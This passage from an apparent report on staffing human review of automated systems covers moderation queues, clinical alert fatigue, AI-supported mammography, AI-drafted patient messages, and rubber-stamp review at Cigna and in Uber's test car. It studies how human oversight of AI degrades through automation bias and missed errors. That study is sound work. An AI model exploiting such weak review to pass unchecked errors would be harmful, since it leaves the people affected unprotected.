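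People also do part of the work before the agent starts. The team argued about how much of the method to explain in the instructions. Detailed instructions prevent some mistakes, but a scientist has to write them, and if they are detailed enough, the scientist has already done the difficult part of the task. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but used more computing.

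Passi and Singh studied a team whose job was to evaluate agents, so its members probably checked more carefully than a busy scientist would. Their report describes individual cases and doesn't measure how often such errors occur or how many hours the checking took. A company could measure its own checking time by asking reviewers to record all the time they spend on an agent's work for a week, including writing instructions and repairing results, and comparing the total with the minutes in the approval log.

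## How content moderation is staffed

Social media companies were rationing human review long before AI agents needed supervision. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. That is more than 130,000 posts a day for each reviewer, so people can review only a tiny share.

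### From filter to reviewer

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes three kinds of automated filter. Rate limits stop accounts that act too quickly to be human. Matching software finds copies of material Meta has already judged to break its rules. AI models estimate how likely a new post is to break a rule, then leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a reviewer. Reviewers also see posts that users have reported, and they usually handle appeals.

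In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and similar items in the European Union, 81% of them automatically. The automated share was 99% for spam and 94% for nudity, but 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Software can recognise most nudity from the picture, but bullying is harder to identify because an insult may be a joke between friends. The cases left for people are therefore harder than average.

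Meta orders the review queue by how severe the violation would be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. This is close to the expected-loss rule for agents, with the loss depending on how many people have yet to see the post:

expected harm = chance of a violation × harm per view × views still to come.

Suppose one post is 80% likely to be spam, would do 1 unit of harm per view and will get 2,000 more views. Its expected harm is 1,600. Another is 10% likely to incite violence, but would do 50 units of harm per view and will get 10,000 more views. Its expected harm is 50,000, so a reviewer should see it first, although it is probably harmless. If the review happens after 90% of those views, it can prevent only 10% of the expected harm. A post that is almost certain to break a rule may not need a reviewer, because the software can remove it immediately.

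Knowing who reported a post also helps. Facebook acted on about 19% of users' notices of illegal content. For notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations approved by national regulators, the figure was 79%, or 43% including 339 notices that Meta couldn't assign to Facebook or Instagram. Even at the lower figure, reviewers would find about twice as many violations per hour in trusted flaggers' notices as in users' notices, if both kinds take equally long to review.

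### How many moderators a platform needs

Suppose a platform sends people a million items a day and each takes 30 seconds to review. That is 8,333 hours of work. A moderator on an eight-hour shift might have six productive hours after breaks, training and meetings. If moderators spend 85% of that time reviewing, the platform needs about 1,630 of them on duty each day. The other 15% is spare capacity. The Erlang C formula shows that queues need spare capacity to keep waits short, especially small queues for one language or subject.

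Keeping 1,630 people on duty every day requires about 2,290 staff if each works five days a week, or about 2,700 after allowing for 15% absence.

| Change to the example | Moderators employed |
|---|---|
| None | 2,700 |
| Each item takes 60 seconds | 5,400 |
| Moderators have five productive hours a day | 3,200 |
| A second person reviews 5% of items | 2,800 |
| AI takes half the items, and the rest take 45 seconds each | 2,000 |
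| AI takes half the items, and the rest take 60 seconds each | 2,700 |

A platform needs twice as many moderators to review the same number of items if each review takes twice as long. When AI takes over the easy cases, the remaining ones take longer on average. If AI handles half of the reviews and the rest take twice the previous average, the platform saves no moderator time.

Small changes to the escalation threshold can also be expensive. On a platform with two billion posts a day, sending another 0.1% of them to people would add two million reviews a day and require about 5,400 more moderators.

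If the platform pays for eight-hour shifts and absences, each 30-second decision uses about 55 seconds of paid time. Under the same conditions, the 90-second invoice check that appeared to cost $2 would cost about $3.70. A company that counts only the seconds spent on each decision will hire too few reviewers.

Moderating a small language takes more people than the volume of posts suggests, because keeping one moderator on duty around the clock takes about five employees, however few posts arrive. In the first half of 2025, Meta had three reviewers for Estonian, one for Maltese and none for Irish across Facebook and Instagram. *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024) reported that TikTok had no dedicated Maltese moderators.

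### Turnover and psychological harm

The staffing calculation also leaves out turnover. If 30% of the 2,700 moderators leave each year and each replacement trains for four weeks, training takes about 3,200 weeks of work a year, or the time of about 70 full-time employees. Mistakes by people who are still learning the rules may be a bigger problem than the training time.

Moderators may also spend their shifts viewing violence and abuse. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, lists trauma among moderators in developing countries as one of the harms of running platforms this large. Poor pay and treatment can make the job worse. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, notes that Sama, Meta's longtime moderation contractor in Africa, has been called a "sweatshop" for mistreating its low-paid staff.

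Meta says its contracts require psychological support, which can include individual and group sessions and a service available at any hour. If breaks and counselling took one productive hour from each moderator's day, the platform in the example would need about 540 more moderators. The company pays for that hour, but if it doesn't provide the time, the moderators bear much of the harm. Counting only wages in the cost per review therefore makes distressing work look cheaper than it is.

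### Deferral when reviewers have a queue

The calculation so far treats each day's posts as a single batch. Lykouris and Weng model what happens as posts arrive one after another and reviewers fall behind. Their algorithm makes three decisions:

- **Classification:** whether a new post stays up or comes down for now.
- **Admission:** whether the post also enters the review queue.
- **Scheduling:** which waiting post the next free reviewer sees.

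The reviewer corrects the classification if it was wrong, and the decision becomes training data. This feedback arrives only after a reviewer reaches the post in the queue, and posts that never enter the queue produce none.

Each post does some harm or good for as long as it is online and people still look at it, which Lykouris and Weng call its lifetime. The algorithm decides whether to keep a post based only on its type, so it will sometimes keep a harmful post or remove a good one. If the average loss per period is *r* when the algorithm makes the best choice it can, and the post's lifetime is ℓ, then the average total loss from leaving the post to the algorithm is *r* × ℓ.

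Chow's rule would compare this loss with a fixed cost of deferral. To see why that fails, suppose *r* is 0.5 and ℓ is 10,000 periods, so leaving a post unreviewed loses 5,000. One post arrives each period, all posts are of the same type, and the only reviewer needs two periods per post. If the fixed cost is below 5,000, the algorithm defers every post. The queue keeps growing, and after about 10,000 periods new posts wait longer than their lifetime, so reviewing them achieves nothing. If the fixed cost is above 5,000, the algorithm defers nothing and the reviewer sits idle.

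The best policy is to review about half of the posts, but a fixed cost treats identical posts identically. The real cost of deferring a post, like that of an agent's escalation, depends on how many cases are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng's rule, called BACID, therefore admits a post if

β × *r* × ℓ ≥ *Q*,

where *Q* is the number of posts of the same type in the queue. They set β to 1/√(*K*ℓ_max), where *K* is the number of types and ℓ_max the longest lifetime. In the example β is 0.01, so the algorithm admits posts as long as no more than 50 are waiting. An admitted post waits about 100 periods, or 1% of its lifetime. The average loss across all posts is about 2,525, compared with 2,500 if reviews involved no waiting and 5,000 under either fixed cost. With several types, the next review goes to the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed.

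The main guarantee compares BACID with an ideal policy that has the same reviewers but no waiting. The ideal policy must match the posts it admits to the available reviewer time within windows of at most *w* periods. BACID's additional loss per period is at most a constant times

*w*√(*K*ℓ_max) + *K*.

If the longest lifetime quadruples, the main term only doubles, while the additional loss from a policy that reviews everything or nothing can quadruple. The guarantee holds even when arrivals and staffing change over time. Lykouris and Weng also prove that no fixed, non-random rule can guarantee a better growth rate than the square root.

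BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type of post tends to be. If the algorithm has to learn this from reviewers' decisions, it may not get the decisions it needs. In one of the paper's examples, long-lived text posts fill the queue, so reviewers never see a video and the algorithm keeps every video online, although 95% are harmful. The paper's solution is to give priority to one post at a time from a type whose harmfulness is still uncertain. This serves the same purpose as checking a few low-risk payments at random.

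The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows each post's lifetime. Real reviewers make mistakes, so the guarantee probably overstates what a queue of a given length can achieve.

### What the platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish moderation figures twice a year. Social Media Today reported that Meta's count of EU moderators fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in its next report. The publication also reported that TikTok had 3,738 EU moderators in the first half of 2026, 64 more than six months earlier but 41% fewer than in the first half of 2024.

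| | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| EU moderators, latest report | about 5,900 | 3,738 |
| EU moderators, earlier report | about 7,700 | 6,354 |
| Removals made automatically | 81% (Facebook, first half of 2025) | 94.1% (first half of 2026) |

The staff numbers are hard to compare. About two thirds of the reviewers Meta listed by EU language in 2025 worked in Spanish or Portuguese, and these teams also cover posts from outside Europe. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who work in any language. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found no explanation of what that number covered.

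The share of automatic removals is also a poor measure of moderators' workload. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, so people were involved in about 6 million removals. That is roughly nine a day for each moderator, which would take less than five minutes at 30 seconds each. They presumably spend most of their time on posts they leave up, longer videos and appeals, which the share doesn't include.

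A platform's error rate depends on whether it divides mistakes by removals or by all posts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put mistaken removals at about one in ten removals, but less than one in 1,000 of all posts. The second figure is much lower because Meta removes very few posts, and it would be low even if the filters missed most violations. Trujillo and colleagues show that Facebook reported 100% accuracy for its automated moderation but a recall of 52%, meaning it caught about half of the violations. YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and a recall of 0.15% for users' posts.

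Appeals provide another way to estimate how often platforms remove content by mistake. In the first half of 2025, Facebook users appealed against 2.25 million removals and Facebook restored 786,034 items, or 35%. The European Commission found that platforms had reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions since the law took effect. The error rate for all removals is probably lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. Restored items made up 3.3% of all Facebook's removals, but that probably underestimates the error rate because most people never appeal. Meta's own figure of one in ten is between 3.3% and 35%.

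Averages can also hide large differences between languages. For Facebook and Instagram together, Meta later restored 4.1% of what it had removed or restricted automatically. For Facebook posts in EU languages, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The rate for every language was higher than the overall figure, which presumably also covers other kinds of decisions, such as those about accounts. German had 635 reviewers and a rate of 18.5%, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain all the differences.

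TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were correct, according to Social Media Today. At that rate, it would wrongly remove more than two million uploads in six months. Trujillo and colleagues warn against relying on such figures without checking them. YouTube, for example, reported about 30 million actions against users' posts under its own rules, but submitted only 170,000 to the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

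### Replacing moderators with AI

Meta has moved quickly to automate the review work still done by people. By June 2026, language models had taken over about half of its human review requests, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) reports that Meta aimed to automate more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. This target refers to workload, although the title of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) suggests a 90% cut in staff.

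In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff. According to Harrison Dupré, the employees complained that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and remove posts they shouldn't. Users also find it harder to reach someone who can correct a mistake. Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If 10% of people's removals were mistakes, 8.7% of the AI's would be. The systems could make that many fewer mistakes on average and still do worse than people in some languages.

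Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that about 91% of removals on Facebook were correct at the end of June 2026, about the same as in the third quarter of 2025. Views of nudity on Facebook fell, which Meta attributes to language models. But Meta produced these figures itself, and they predate the employees' complaints by several months.

Measuring the effects may also become harder. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says Meta is starting to use AI to help estimate how much harmful content remains online. If this AI misses the same violations as the AI that removes them, the estimate could fall even as harmful content increases. A sample that people label independently would guard against this. Automated errors can also spread quickly. Meta says that in late 2025 a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

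### What carries over to AI agents

A company with many agents could order its review queue in much the same way, by how likely an error is, how much damage it would do and how soon. It could also test automated checks the way Meta tests new filters. Before letting a filter remove anything, Meta records what the filter would have done with current posts and has people check those decisions. The payment company could likewise run an automated check for two weeks without letting it block payments. Meta also audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers.

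Second reviews are harder to copy, because platforms rely on users to find many of the mistakes. Someone whose post a platform removes has a reason to complain. A supplier whose payment the agent wrongly holds back will also complain, but a fraudster who gets paid will not, so a company that reviewed only complaints would miss many of the payments it shouldn't have made. It would need random checks of completed payments to find them.

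Platforms can also act first and review later, because they can often restore a removed post. Half of the appeals on Facebook and Instagram got a decision within about an hour. Correcting a decision later doesn't recover lost views or help people who have already seen a harmful post, but the correction may still apply for most of the post's lifetime. A company still has to check an agent's irreversible actions before the agent takes them.

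The biggest difference may be the time each decision takes. Moderators apply the same published rules to short items, often with little context, while people reviewing an agent's work usually have to reconstruct the context first. In the Magentic-UI study, the checklist took nine minutes per wrong result. At that rate, a million items a day would need about 48,000 reviewers instead of 2,700. A workforce as large as content moderation's could therefore review many small, self-contained actions, but only a small fraction of agents' finished work.

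## How medicine rations attention to alerts and AI findings

Clinical decision support is software that warns or advises clinicians as they work. If a doctor prescribes aspirin to a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, for example, an alert may warn that the combination can cause bleeding. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Unlike in human oversight of AI agents, the software checks the person, but every alert still takes time the doctor could spend on other patients.

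### Justified overrides and missed warnings

Clinicians override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined earlier studies and put the override rate at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) analyzed 16 studies and put the rate at 90%.

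An override may be the right decision, for example when the doctor knows about the interaction, thinks the patient needs both drugs, and plans to test the patient's blood. But the doctor may also have dismissed the alert without noticing a danger that should have changed the prescription. "Will monitor", the reason doctors gave most often, does little to distinguish these cases. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If clinicians override 80 of 100 alerts, about three to more than 70 of those overrides could be inappropriate.

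Few researchers measure the difference. Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found that, of 22 systematic reviews, three reported inappropriate overrides and only one gave a measurable definition of alert fatigue. They recommend measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

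Ray and colleagues also explain how override rates could help to identify why clinicians override alerts. If the only cause is fatigue, clinicians should override every kind of alert at a similar rate. If they override some kinds much more than others, they may be underestimating a particular danger, or the alert may be badly designed. In that case, making the serious alerts clearer might do more good than reducing the number of alerts.

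### What makes clinicians ignore alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians ignore alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians get too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is that they gradually stop responding to an alert they have seen many times. The study covered three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York City. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as one that a patient was due for a flu vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

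Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any one of them. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance. The number of patients or visits a clinician had each year made no detectable difference. Clinicians also didn't generally lose interest in new reminders over time. Ancker and colleagues could follow six of these, and acceptance peaked early and then declined only for the flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients who came later had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

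If the extra reminders cause the 30% fall in acceptance, adding one can reduce the number that clinicians act on. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 reminders per visit. With a fourth reminder, acceptance falls to 14% and the clinician acts on 0.56. But the true fall could be from 18% to 40%, and at 18% the clinician would act on slightly more reminders after the fourth was added. The study also compared different clinicians instead of varying the number of reminders, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

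These findings don't quite match Turan's model, in which reviewers get worse with each review they do. In Ancker's data, the effect depended on how many reminders came with each visit and how many were repeats. Ancker's yearly totals can't show whether clinicians tire over a single day, so both effects could be real. A company that only limited each reviewer's daily requests might therefore miss part of the problem.

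### The time that alerts take

Suppose a hospital's software produces 40 alerts a day for a dangerous infection, four of them are true, and each alert takes six minutes to check. Checking all 40 takes staff four hours, or one hour per infected patient found. A nurse who has only two hours and checks the alerts in random order will find two of the four patients on average.

The hospital could save time by giving each alert a quick first look. If one minute is enough to rule out 27 of the 36 false alerts, staff spend 40 minutes on first looks and 78 minutes on full checks of the 13 remaining alerts, for a total of just under two hours. They still find all four patients, unless a first look wrongly rules one out.

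Software could also remove repeats. In Ancker's data, about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats for the same patient in the same year. Removing repeats of drug alerts that clinicians had already overridden would have lost about one acceptance per 1,000 repeats. Doing the same for reminders would have lost about 120 per 1,000. That makes sense, since a patient who refuses a vaccine in March may agree to it in October.

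The 99.9% override rate doesn't prove that the repeat alerts were useless, because clinicians may have overridden them out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alerts can create this habit and lead clinicians to overlook true ones. A hospital could have a pharmacist review a sample of repeat alerts before switching them off.

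### Net benefit when staff are short

An alert helps a patient only if someone has time to act on it. The usual measure of whether a predictive model is worth using is its net benefit, which credits the model for patients it flags correctly and subtracts a penalty for those it flags wrongly:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × *t*/(1 − *t*)) ÷ number of patients.

Here *t* is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want to act, much like the escalation threshold for an agent. If a nurse would visit up to ten patients to help one, *t* is 10%, and each needless visit offsets one ninth of the benefit of a useful one.

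This calculation assumes that staff act on every flag. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) uses the term "realized net benefit" for the benefit that remains when staff can't. In one example, a model recommends patients for intensive care when only three beds are available. If the model correctly flags five patients, two of them gain nothing from being flagged.

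A limit like this can change which model is better. Suppose ten of a hospital's 100 patients will get worse overnight, and two models each flag 20 patients for a nurse to visit. Model A's 20 include nine of the ten, and model B's include seven, so A is more accurate. But B is more often right about the patients it scores highest. The table shows what happens if the nurse visits the highest-scoring patients first. Net benefit is in useful visits per 100 patients.

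| Visits the nurse can make | Patients found with A | Patients found with B | Net benefit of A | Net benefit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 7 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The hospital should choose A if the nurse has time for 20 visits and B if there is time for only five. If the software showed flags without scores, the nurse would have to pick five of the 20 patients at random, and would find an average of 2.25 patients with A and 1.75 with B. Showing the nurse the scores would help much more than switching to the more accurate model.

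The more accurate model is often still more useful when staff can see only a limited number of patients. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* compared two models that predict hospital readmissions, one of which used laboratory results. Staff saw roughly the same number of patients with either model, but the model that used laboratory results predicted many more of the readmissions and saved significantly more money. A hospital can check whether a more accurate model would help it by comparing models at the number of patients its staff can see.

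*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020) simulated the effect of limited staff time at Stanford Hospital. The model estimated each new patient's risk of dying within a year, so that doctors could talk with those at high risk about the care they would want. By the paper's cost figures, a conversation saved about $8,500 if the patient needed one and wasted about $3,300 if not, so it was worth having if the chance of need exceeded about 28%. These figures count only health spending, which Jung and colleagues call a convenient stand-in for benefits such as avoiding unwanted care.

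The department admitted about nine patients a day. In the simulation, having time for one conversation a day achieved just under half of the greatest possible benefit, and having time for five achieved nearly all of it, because four or more patients rarely needed a conversation on the same day. But only conversations with patients who needed them counted toward the daily limit, so false alarms never used up a doctor's time. A real department would need time for more conversations to get the same benefit.

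Patients also left hospital before doctors could finish these conversations. More than half of stays lasted three days or less, and a conversation could take days to arrange with the family. The benefit fell to about two thirds of the maximum when there was time for three conversations a day, each took an average of two days to complete, and one patient in ten was ruled out for other reasons. Reaching half of the missed patients after they went home raised the benefit to 76% of the maximum. This helped more than adding one conversation a day in hospital, whatever the starting capacity.

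Singh and colleagues also consider relaxing a limit by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive has worse consequences. A company that borrows staff from other departments to check an agent's work faces a similar trade-off, since a needless check takes those staff away from their own jobs.

### Fewer readings in breast cancer screening

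A large Swedish trial tested whether AI could allocate radiologists' time. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to standard or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The score determined how much human attention each case got, as the review policies in READY do.

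| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening didn't find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The radiologists also did 44% less reading in the trial's interim results, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. That is about 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000. The reduction could not have exceeded 50%, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

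This is strong evidence that a risk score can ration review safely. Random assignment made the two groups alike, whereas users chose their own approval mode in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Interval cancers also revealed many of the mistakes that both radiologists and software had missed, and a log of approvals can't reveal mistakes of that kind. The false alarm rate was the same in both groups, so the AI group didn't detect more cancers simply by calling back more healthy women.

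The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether fewer cancers were missed. The true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it narrowly did.

The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed during the follow-up period without AI. Finding them early may save lives later, though some might never have caused harm.

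Besides sorting the scans, the AI marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University. The trial can't separate the effects of sorting and marking, but the marks may well account for much of the higher detection rate, since it is hard to see how fewer readings alone would find more cancers. A company that copied only the sorting could hope to save time without missing more errors, but shouldn't expect to catch more.

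Researchers have also studied letting the lowest-risk scans skip radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that workload fell by 62.1% for standard digital mammograms and 65.5% for three-dimensional ones. With standard mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women, but the recall rate also rose by 1.3%. The researchers called for more work on the legal and safety issues. If no radiologist read the lowest-risk scans, nobody would notice a cancer that the AI had scored as low risk.

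### Radiologists with wrong advice

The trial measured how radiologists did with an AI that was usually helpful, but *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the advice was often wrong. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

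| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The harm would depend on how often the AI is wrong. If 30% of its suggestions were wrong, as in the last 40 scans, inexperienced readers would rate about 62% of scans correctly. If only 2% were wrong and they trusted the AI just as much, they would rate about 79% correctly. But they might check a better AI less carefully, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

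AI can also make people see problems that aren't there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. The exact figures are uncertain because each group did only 30 readings per condition, but experience helped in both experiments.

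Two readers who see the same wrong AI rating may make the same mistake, so a hospital that wants two independent opinions could hide the rating from one of the readers.

### AI-drafted messages to patients

Doctors now also review AI-written text. More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with patient messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The article describes a 2025 experiment in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty reply unedited. Only one doctor corrected all four.

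In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the errors in AI-generated drafts. Yet 90% of them considered the drafts trustworthy. Rarity can't explain most of these misses, because more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, probably a higher share than in daily use.

Some of the errors were hard to see because the draft left something out. One child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed. The advice may seem fine to a doctor who checks only the draft. To find the mistake, the doctor has to read the patient's message and think about the diagnosis, which is most of the work of writing a reply.

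The drafts may not save much time either. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. But Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, says doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. Both could be true of different messages, since a draft may need anything from hardly any editing to a complete rewrite, depending on its quality.

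Drafts that nobody needs also take time to read. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. If 100 messages arrived and drafts saved 20 seconds on each of the 20 replies, staff would lose all the time they saved by spending five seconds on each of the other 80 drafts.

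Even when drafts save time, the saving can be too small to justify the risk. If doctors save 20 seconds on each of 1,000 drafts, they save about 5.6 hours, worth roughly $830 at $150 an hour. If one draft in 200 contains a harmful error that the doctor would not have made alone, and doctors miss two thirds of these errors, more than three reach patients. The drafts are then worth using only if the errors that reach patients cost less than about $250 each on average, and a missed blood clot would cost far more.

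### Why the trial succeeded

Radiologists in the Swedish trial had a tested risk score to show which scans needed a second reader, but the doctors who checked messages had no such guide to finding the four faulty drafts among 18. A score could help them too, if it reflected the danger in the patient's message as well as the quality of the draft. A message that mentions chest pain or a swollen leg might go to a doctor without a draft, so that the doctor has to think about it from the beginning.

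The trial also relied on trained readers who could judge a scan without the AI. Dratsch's results suggest that this skill helps but isn't enough, since even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI also has to be right often enough to do more good than harm, and a hospital can only find out whether it is by measuring outcomes.

The trial took years to measure interval cancers because they are rare and slow to appear. The payment company could run a similar comparison much faster by randomly assigning invoices either to full review or to a system in which clerks check only those with high risk scores. At the error and detection rates used earlier, full review misses six errors per 1,000 invoices. The trial had about 175 interval cancers across both groups. At 1,000 invoices a day, the company would have at least that many missed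 errors after about 30 working days. To count them, it would need a source that doesn't depend on the clerks or the agent, such as suppliers' account statements.

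## Cases in which required human review became a formality

In the Swedish screening trial, at least one radiologist examined every scan. Other organisations have formally required human review, but their reviewers barely looked at what they approved. Cases from health insurance, car testing, immigration enforcement and software show how this can happen and who benefits, but not how often it happens, because they were investigated only after something went wrong or looked suspicious. The experiments with planted errors are better evidence of how much reviewers miss.

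### Insurance claims denied in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, were signing such denials in batches. Software called PXDX first compared each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. Company documents showed that the doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

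Cigna's doctors spent a total of 100 hours on 300,000 claims, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, which at five minutes each would have kept more than 30 doctors busy full time. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

The savings depended on fast review. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor then reviewed it, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims without checking them. Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list after estimating in 2014 that it would deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. If a full review cost $300, reviewing those claims would have cost $5.3 million.

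Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If 1,000 denials were wrong and 5% of those patients appealed, Cigna would never hear about the other 950. Patients with a strong case may appeal more often, but appealing takes persistence. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

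Pressure to work quickly apparently extended beyond PXDX. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, a Cigna doctor who found errors in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the file and said a denial would otherwise have been certain. She said her bosses told her to work faster or risk losing her job.

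Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX speeds up payment for correctly coded claims and reviews claims only after patients have received care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. Even by this account, a doctor might not have opened the patient's medical record. Without the record, a doctor may be able to spot a wrong code, but not judge whether an unusual patient needed the test.

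The lawsuit depends partly on whether such a check counts as a doctor's decision. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of its health plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead, but dismissed the claim for wrongly denied benefits. He also dismissed three of the six named plaintiffs, because Cigna said PXDX had not processed their claims. He assessed only whether the remaining claims were plausible, not whether they were true.

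Another plaintiff left the case in August 2026, leaving two, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the same filing, the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs apply by 29 October to represent other patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the denials that ProPublica counted.

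### One operator in a test car

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had to watch the road, keep her hands close to the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

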